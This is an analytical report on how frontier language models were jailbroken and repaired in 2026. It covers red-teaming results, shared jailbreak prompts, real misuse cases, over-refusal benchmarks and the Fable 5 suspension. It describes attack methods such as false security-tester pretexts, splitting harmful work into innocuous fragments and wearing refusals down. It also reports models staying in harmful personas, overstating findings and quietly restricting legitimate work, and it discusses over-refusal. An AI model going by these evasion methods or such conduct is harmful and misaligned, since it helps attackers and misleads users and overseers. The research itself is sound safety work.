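The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, contains a better result than its predecessors' cards. According to OpenAI, four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which required an attack to unlock material that OpenAI's policies block and leave the model able to do the work. For cybersecurity, OpenAI measured this first on a small part of ExploitBench and then on the whole benchmark.

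These are sensible criteria for finding the most dangerous attacks, but they leave out lesser failures. The card doesn't give the number of attacks that fell short of the threshold, or the number of hours the private testers worked. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and it then added defences against them. Its staff could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which may be why they succeeded where the outside teams did not.

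OpenAI also retested previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks and tried systematic variations of established attacks, but neither produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking models, so it was not necessarily a smaller effort than the 700,000 hours OpenAI spent on GPT-5.6.

The card's section on red-teaming for jailbreaks reports no test by AISI. This is an important gap, because the private teams' results gave little warning of what AISI would find in GPT-5.6. OpenAI had fixed everything those teams reported before launch, yet AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round. Astra may well be much harder to break, as OpenAI's tests of the model alone suggest. But its clean result comes from a different group of testers, so it doesn't show that AISI's experts would fail to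 jailbreak it.

Two days before Astra's release, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of "a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is a grade on a scale that Anthropic helped design, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks that the company considers less serious. Anthropic had also changed its filters to let any Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers had restricted. A technique for getting this help would have been a bypass in June but was unnecessary by September.

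The choice of requests can matter as much as the definition of success. Astra gave safe replies to nearly all of OpenAI's own severe biology requests, even without its filters. SecureBio chose its own requests, and Astra refused only 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, even with safeguards on. Neither test used jailbreaks. SecureBio has noted that answers which aren't refusals can vary greatly in risk. Much of the gap may also reflect disagreement about which requests are dangerous, which a red team can't test if it works only from the developer's list.

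Developers sometimes publish embarrassing results. OpenAI's system cards report AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and its repeated successes against GPT-5.6, along with the institute's warning that more would follow. This makes OpenAI's better result for Astra more credible than it would be from a company that reported only good news. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had also published how many hours the testers spent and which attacks nearly qualified.

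### Did the model fail, or the filters?

In most of these exercises, testers attack the whole product, but OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.5 show how the model and its filters performed separately. Persistent expert red-teamers got the model itself to fail, but the safety reasoner identified the most serious jailbreaks. In the final version, the safeguards as a whole blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak.

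OpenAI's improvements between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were also mainly outside the model. With production filters off, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers who adapt over several turns. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it concentrated on the surrounding system for GPT-5.6, then invested more in the model itself for Astra. So when AISI broke GPT-5.6, it got past filters that OpenAI had just strengthened, but the model's own resistance had barely changed.

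Fable 5's dependence on its classifiers is even clearer in cybersecurity. When Anthropic tested the same underlying model, as Mythos 5, with the safeguards off, it wrote a complete working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 221 of 250 trials. This was a controlled benchmark with no real victim, so the model might still refuse an openly criminal request, but its refusal training clearly doesn't prevent it from doing this kind of work. Anthropic's phrase "extremely difficult" mainly describes the classifiers.

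The two layers can move in opposite directions. In one system card, Anthropic reported no critical jailbreak but also found that the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The jailbreak result alone would not have revealed this decline in the model's own behaviour. Safety instructions in the chat site's system prompt improved its replies.

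Tests of refusal training need to remove the filters and let the attacker adapt. OpenAI's multi-turn test does both. The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if all *n* fail. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. AISI could get a similar measure, expressed in hours, by timing its experts against both the full product and the model alone.

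## Jailbreaks seen in real use

Unlike red-teamers, people who jailbreak models for their own purposes usually work without permission and keep no records, so the evidence about them comes from prompts they share, developers' logs, files that attackers leave exposed, and interviews. In many documented cases, the attackers hid what they wanted the help for, so their requests contained little that the model had been trained to refuse.

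### Prompts shared online

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first large collection of jailbreak prompts from ordinary users. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' own labels. Three people then independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

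"Do Anything Now" is named after the best-known jailbreak prompt, which told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. The researchers first found it on Reddit in January 2023, and versions of it kept appearing until October. They grouped all the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger families.

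Most people who shared jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts refined and shared prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user published 36 prompts over about eight months. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One family of these prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. A collection like this one therefore probably misses the prompts that people guard most carefully.

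Shen and colleagues also tested 55 prompts from the largest families on questions that OpenAI's policies prohibited. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 51.7% on average with one. The best prompt worked every time. The averages across all subjects are a weaker measure of the jailbreaks' effect, because the model answered 41% of the questions without one, including nearly all those about political lobbying, which it had apparently never learned to refuse.

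The same prompts succeeded 10.3% of the time on average against the version released in November 2023, down from 67.1% in June. But the new version also refused to do simple sums when they came with one of these prompts, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Small changes in wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The model also answered as many prohibited questions as before when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt, so it had probably become better at recognising familiar jailbreaks but no better at judging which requests were dangerous.

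The collection doesn't show who used the prompts, or for what. Most of the public evidence on that comes from developers' threat reports.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

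The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. This counts as a jailbreak under Anthropic's usual definition, but it differs from the prompts of 2023 because the operators persuaded Claude that its rules didn't apply, rather than persuading it to ignore them. Claude couldn't check whether they were security testers. Monitoring eventually caught the group because the activity went on for so long.

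Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. This saved the group a lot of labour, but it doesn't show that they needed Claude to get in, since they were well resourced and used mostly standard open-source tools. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

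### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. For some cases, it gives enough detail to tell whether users defeated the safeguards or made requests that the safeguards were never meant to stop.

| Case | How the safeguards performed | What the output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer of surveillance malware | Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user split up the work | Claude helped build and test the tools |
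| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Blocked many requests but not all; the group hid its aims and split up the work | Claude did the work of software engineers on a guided rocket, whose test firing apparently failed |
| Bird flu researcher in a region Anthropic doesn't serve | Classifiers confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Two researchers working on venoms and toxins | Let most of the work through, by design | Real research help, but Anthropic doesn't say that either meant harm |
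| Dating apps with undisclosed AI personas | Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled | About 2.4 million messages in two weeks, in conversations with at least 25,000 people |

The Iranian and Yemeni cases are the clearest examples of people getting past safeguards. In the Iranian case, Claude mostly refused direct requests but was less reliable at refusing requests for fragments of a project. Any safeguard that judges one request at a time has this problem, because the harm may be visible only in the whole project. Most controlled tests would miss this weakness because they use requests that are dangerous in themselves.

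The researchers in the toxin cases did not have to bypass any safeguards. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were working on new compounds that could also become medicines.

The dating apps are harder to classify. Within any one conversation, the operation looked like ordinary role-play, which Claude has no reason to refuse. But in a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. This was a failure of the model itself, and it resembles the finding from open models that a network can detect harm without refusing, though written reasoning is only indirect evidence of a model's internal processing.

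A refusal may achieve little even if the user never gets around it. The operator of a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security forces into acting against them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused, but the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources and continued.

### Criminals and their logs

Some criminals seem to have worn down a model's refusals. According to the Israeli security firm Gambit Security, whose findings appear in AI Productivity's *Hackers Used Claude to Steal 195 Million Mexican Tax Records*, Claude at first refused to help attackers target Mexican government systems but gave way over more than 1,000 prompts, and the attackers took data from nine systems. If the account is right, Claude's help mattered to the attack. The headline figure of 195 million needs some caution because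 it is well above Mexico's population. In Franco's automated tests, extra rounds of rewording added little, but a person who sends 1,000 prompts toward one goal has much more room to adapt.

A fraud case comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. *A Russian speaker and jailbroken Gemini went on a hacking spree* (Lyons, 2026) recounts a report by the security company TrendAI on a "low-skilled" man who targeted supporters of Donald Trump. Between September 2025 and May 2026, he used a jailbroken Gemini to impersonate an American veteran, steal passwords and empty at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. He paid for almost nothing because he used 73 access keys, which were probably stolen. Security Boulevard (2026) adds that he had run the fraud operation for about five years and that it was small until he began using Gemini. The model evidently helped him expand, though much of the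 work, such as writing posts in the voice of a veteran, required no dangerous knowledge.

Criminals can also buy a jailbreak instead of finding one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports research by Cato CTRL on a Russian-speaking criminal who went from posting a tutorial to selling an attack tool in three months. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as running its own model, relies on jailbroken commercial models.

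Misuse doesn't always involve a jailbreak, however. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT users who tried to develop malware, including a program for controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked their accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups, partly because the users had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram. Remote-control programs also have legitimate uses, so a model might help with parts of the code without a jailbreak.

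Prompt logs from attackers' computers are evidence not selected by AI developers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Cisco's Talos security team collected from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed the logs by accident, and that hackers of all skill levels were easily getting past safeguards, mostly on closed models, which run only on their developers' servers.

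Yet Antipov (2026) had reported a few weeks earlier, in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, that hackers were boycotting the main commercial chatbots in large numbers. The Talos logs can't show whether this is true, because criminals who avoid these products wouldn't appear in them. People who leave their logs exposed are probably also less careful than most.

### Boko Haram

A study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge is the source of reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

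Former members of one faction described training sessions between 2023 and 2025 where foreign operatives handed out laptops and showed commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI tools. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. Members of the rival faction said they had learned from different jihadist contacts, which makes the accounts more credible than if they had all come from one circle.

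Juelich concluded that AI had helped users plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosive devices, and that they had "successfully circumvented some safeguards", as ADF Magazine quotes her. Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the users disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign also disguised their requests as legitimate work.

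In other cases, the model may never have refused. ASIS International mentions fighters who used AI to work out how to get motorcycles over defensive trenches, and others who learned to maintain stolen firearms. Stunt riders and licensed gun owners could ask similar questions. Training a model to refuse such questions would turn away many harmless users and might stop few attackers.

The former members believed the help mattered. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But interviews can't establish exactly what a model answered or whether the answer was correct, and memories of sessions between 2023 and 2025 are weak evidence about the safeguards of late 2026. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the expected effect of AI on terrorism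 is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's examples are compatible with that, since many concern everyday problems of running an armed group.

### What threat reports miss

Developers can report only the misuse they detect. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The true number of offending accounts depends on the share that it catches:

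offending accounts = 832 ÷ share detected

Nobody can use the cases Anthropic reports to calculate how often refusals fail in practice, because the share it catches is unknown. If it catches half, there were about 1,700 cases in total, and if it catches a tenth, there were more than 8,000. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the company's September report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse, and Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse".

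Some users also hide their activity. Attackers who use a stolen access key appear in the records as the key's legitimate owner. One platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate sent its traffic through a service that retained no data. Anthropic also can't see what happens to an influence operation's content after it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on outside research to judge the effect.

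Developers then choose which cases to publish. Their incentives are mixed, because a threat report advertises their vigilance and the power of their models but also exposes their failures. The National (2026) quotes a user of X who complained that Anthropic's claims can't be verified. Outsiders largely can't check the conversations, but they can check some of the rest. Martin notes that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in its comparable reports, published technical traces that security teams can look for in their own systems. Two months earlier, Microsoft had also described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in one of the Russian cases.

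Anthropic found only one case of misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos in the period, which involved a company copying a model's abilities. It says the models' safeguards greatly reduce harmful cyber use. However, Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that time. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records a Russian-speaking hacker's unverified claim to have got past Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions within a day of release.

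Attackers may also have preferred models that refused less. Timm and colleagues warned that people stopped by one model could "shop around" for another, and the virologists' platform did this automatically. Its developer set it up to send biology requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce over-refusal. Claude's safeguards worked in this case, but the researchers could still get help from other models.

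Open-weight models make such moves harder to trace. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, November 2026) reported Malbear Labs' finding that a jailbroken DeepSeek agent had spent two weeks attacking a telecommunications company. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy leaves no conversations on DeepSeek's servers and has no account that DeepSeek could ban.

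## What happens after a jailbreak is found: repairs, retests and over-refusal

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model, build or improve a classifier, or act against the accounts that used it. The results of the repair are also evidence about refusal training. If the original prompt stops working but a reworded version still succeeds, the repair has not fixed the underlying weakness.

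### How fast repairs work and how far they reach

Acting against an account is usually the quickest repair. A ban stops the user from trying any jailbreak, but it doesn't affect anyone else who has the prompt. OpenAI can also ask a flagged user to apply for a trusted access programme. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

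A new classifier takes longer, but the developer can train it without changing the chat model. Anthropic took less than three weeks to build one after the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though that figure doesn't cover other techniques. Because the chat model itself is unchanged, the same attack may still work wherever the developer switches the classifier off.

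Retraining is generally the slowest repair because it can change how the model responds to unrelated requests, which the developer then has to retest. It may also generalise furthest, since a model that has learned why a request is dangerous can refuse new versions of it.

Testers need to try the original prompt, new wordings of the same technique, and different techniques to find out how far a repair generalises. The original prompt alone isn't enough. When Shen and colleagues retested ChatGPT in 2023, small changes in wording revived a blocked jailbreak. Testers also need to try harmless requests that look like the attack, to check for over-refusal.

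### An old jailbreak on a new DeepSeek model

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The testers used DeepSeek's own API to ask for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every plainly worded request.

The testers then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It needed no changes, took about 15 minutes of effort and worked on every request. Two further attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across the areas tested, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

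DeepSeek had either not tried to repair the known weakness or tried and failed, so this retest can't show how well a successful repair generalises. It does show that a model can score perfectly on plain requests and still be jailbroken. One of the attacks also exploited the model's tendency to continue an answer already begun, which Qi and colleagues had found in much older open models. At least one large model released in 2026 still had that weakness.

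DeepSeek can train a better successor and add filters to its own service, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. As Struppek and colleagues point out, a jailbreak of those copies will work indefinitely. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from open models by altering the weights directly, so someone with the skill to do that may not need a jailbreak. People without that skill can get the same access by copying a jailbreak prompt.

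### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Timm and colleagues ran their 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques on Grok 4.3 at the start of July 2026 and on its successor, Grok 4.5, about two weeks later. Ten of the expert's 500 combinations were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, at least as many universal jailbreaks worked against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall against Grok 4.5.

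Grok 4.5's results improved only in biology, which looks more like the effect of a filter built for that subject than a general improvement in refusing dangerous requests. A general improvement should have shown up in several areas. Grok 4.5's filters blocked most plain biology requests, though the researchers don't report the same figure for Grok 4.3.

Barton-Cooper's jailbreak had almost stopped working by the time he tried it on Grok 4.5, but most of FAR.AI's expert combinations were universal against the same model in at least one area. Anyone who retested only his prompt would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

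Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying the prompts because they expected developers to have patched widely circulated prompts, but new wordings to often still exploit the underlying weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than they would have predicted, since even the exact prompt still worked.

### What OpenAI's jailbreak test contained

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are the clearest published evidence of a repair to the model itself, because the company ran the tests without its production filters. Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote prompts to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. OpenAI then gave every model the same fixed set of these prompts, and the table shows how often each refused to provide unsafe help.

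| Subject of the jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |

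In cybersecurity, the 95% confidence interval was 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra, so chance can't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, as we would expect if OpenAI had mainly improved the filters between those two models.

Half the prompts in each test came from the attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data. The published results combine the two halves, but they still set limits on what happened in the unfamiliar half. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if all those failures were in the unfamiliar half, its refusal rate there was at least:

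100% − (2 × 2.7%) = 94.6%

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the whole set, so it refused at most 11.6% of the unfamiliar half. Astra's refusal rate was therefore at least 83 percentage points higher on biology prompts from an attacker it had not trained against.

The same calculation is much less informative for the better-known cybersecurity result. Astra must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar half, but GPT-5.6 Sol could have refused anywhere from 18% to 100% of it. The biology figures are therefore stronger evidence that Astra learned something general.

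The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because attacks aimed at earlier models tend to make a new model look better. A fairer test would give attackers the same amount of time to find new prompts against each model. OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers come closer to this, and Astra improved on those too. But the unfamiliar attacker in those tests may still have been more like the attackers used in training than a skilled person would be.

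A high refusal rate can also be a sign of over-refusal. GPT-6 Luna is OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, yet it refused more of the cybersecurity prompts than GPT-6 Sol did. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### Measuring over-refusal

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Researchers therefore build separate tests from harmless requests that models are likely to refuse. *OR-Bench*, the first large one, contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts. *Health-ORSC-Bench* does the same for health, with 31,920 harmless prompts that come close to dangerous subjects. Of the 30 models tested, those optimised for safety often refused up to 80% of the hardest prompts. Ordinary patients would get far fewer refusals, because the researchers deliberately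 chose borderline prompts.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison for biological research. It contains 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set present the task in the same way and differ only in biological risk, so a model that reacts only to the style of a request should treat all three alike.

Nine of the models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Among those nine, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. *RefusalBench* combines the two rates in a score called Youden's J:

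J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. On these results, Grok 4.20 scores at least 0.92 and Kimi K2.6 at most 0.09, although both look very safe if we count only dangerous requests. But the prompts contain no jailbreaks, and other versions of Grok did badly in FAR.AI's tests, so a model that judges plain requests well may still be easy to jailbreak.

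Youden's J is also a useful way to check whether Astra's extra refusals in biology were worthwhile. SecureBio tested both products with their safeguards on:

| Product | Refused among requests SecureBio thought it should refuse | Refused among harmless requests | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 0.652 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 0.782 |

Astra did better by this measure, though it refused nearly five times as many harmless requests. The trade-off seems to have been easier to avoid outside biology. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

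### Why rare attacks make strict filters expensive

Youden's J gives equal weight to the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless requests blocked. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, a repair that slightly raises the share of harmless requests blocked can block many more additional harmless requests than additional attacks.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above a threshold. It handles a million requests, including 100 attacks. The figures in this table are illustrative. The rates are roughly what one classifier would produce at three thresholds if the scores for attacks and for harmless requests each followed a bell curve and the two curves overlapped.

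| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that stop an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | About 1,000 (0.1%) | 7.4% |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | About 10,000 (1%) | 0.9% |
| Very strict | 99 | 1 | About 50,000 (5%) | 0.2% |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the strict one stops 15 more attacks and blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests, or 600 for each extra attack stopped. Tightening the threshold one step further stops only four more attacks and blocks about 40,000 more harmless requests, or 10,000 for each. Whether either step is worth it depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. A developer might accept 10,000 blocked harmless requests to prevent serious help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent help with a crude phishing email.

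A better classifier can catch more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests, because its scores for the two groups overlap less. If only the threshold changes, catching more attacks also means blocking more harmless requests.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes the classifiers less likely to miss a disguised attack. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because the attacker may get only material that Anthropic had blocked out of caution.

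Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than any earlier model's. At launch, it blocked almost every biology question, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company argued that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Two months later, Anthropic reported a better classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules on permitted and blocked content, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer more questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional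 biologists gained much less than patients and students.

These blocks came from the classifier, so they are weak evidence about Fable 5's refusal training. In its tests of general safety areas, Anthropic found that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests.

Blocks can also fall because the policy changed rather than because the classifier became more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the company's programming tool should expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed everyone to search for software vulnerabilities. The announcement doesn't give the share of attacks missed before and after, so readers can't tell how much accuracy improved. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the model's safeguards kept a wide margin because its cybersecurity abilities had grown, and they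 still intervene more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

Developers can also make each wrong block less disruptive. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model, and OpenAI lets GPT-5.6 users retry them on one. Users can use such options or report a mistake only if they know a safeguard has intervened. At launch, Fable 5 restricted help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but it later apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restrictions visible.

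Developers can also avoid the trade-off by setting different limits for different users. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. With the safeguards OpenAI offers approved defenders, it completed 92%. Separate limits help defenders without loosening the limits for everyone, but they make a stolen or dishonestly obtained defender account much more valuable.

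### Can developers close the gaps?

Timm and colleagues argue that developers can close the gaps they found with known methods. They recommend monitoring, filtering both requests and answers, and training models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's. They also advise developers to turn each jailbreak they discover into a reusable template and to test combinations, because automated tests that find weaknesses with little effort can also supply material for fixing them.

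FAR.AI's own comparison is good evidence for this view. Its testing found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, but hundreds of attacks succeeded against Grok and Gemini. However, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have needed more than a year of repeated improvement to build these defences. The test also contains only harmful requests, so it can't show how many harmless ones a developer with weaker defences would have to block to match them.

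Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute has helped OpenAI and Anthropic defend against the attacks it found, describes attacks and defences as evolving together with no obvious end. In January 2026 *A Safety Report*, a comparison of five models, found that developers had often dealt with attacks that used fixed templates, but that attacks that split a harmful aim into steps over several turns remained highly effective. GPT-5.2 did best, with a worst-case safety score of 82%, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4%.

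These views mostly concern different attackers. The best safeguards already resist people who rely on public techniques, but not yet experts who invent new ones. A useful measure of progress against experts would be how long they take to find a new jailbreak after each fix, reported alongside the share of harmless requests blocked. If that time keeps rising while the share stays level, repairs are making progress even if they never end.

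## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the attempts to grade severity

Developers can't fix every jailbreak at once, so they have to judge which ones are most dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that Claude Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks. The AI industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and the dispute soon led to two proposals.

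### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Within three days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

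On 12 June the government placed Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

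The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, which suggests that the government cared at least as much about who could use a model as about what it could do.

### Two accounts of the same report

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to lead the administration's AI policy, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's cyber capabilities. By his account, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario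 Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem.

Sacks gave this account under his own name, but he introduced it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand evidence of what Amodei said.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. It objected to recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding. CNAS notes that Anthropic said it had so far received only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak.

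After two weeks of reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published a comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Its published timeline leaves out its conversations with officials before the order, so it doesn't show whether Amodei refused to act, as Sacks claimed.

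Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and sided with Anthropic. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. She also thought the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that any defender would ask. Her testimony is valuable because she had read the evidence and spoke on the record, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

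### What rests on anonymous sources

Much of the account of how the government reached its decision comes from anonymous sources. Sources told Axios that Amazon had called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies had contacted officials by the next morning. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

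An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true, but if Anthropic never learned what the threat was, its refusal to withdraw the model is little evidence of how it would have treated a documented flaw.

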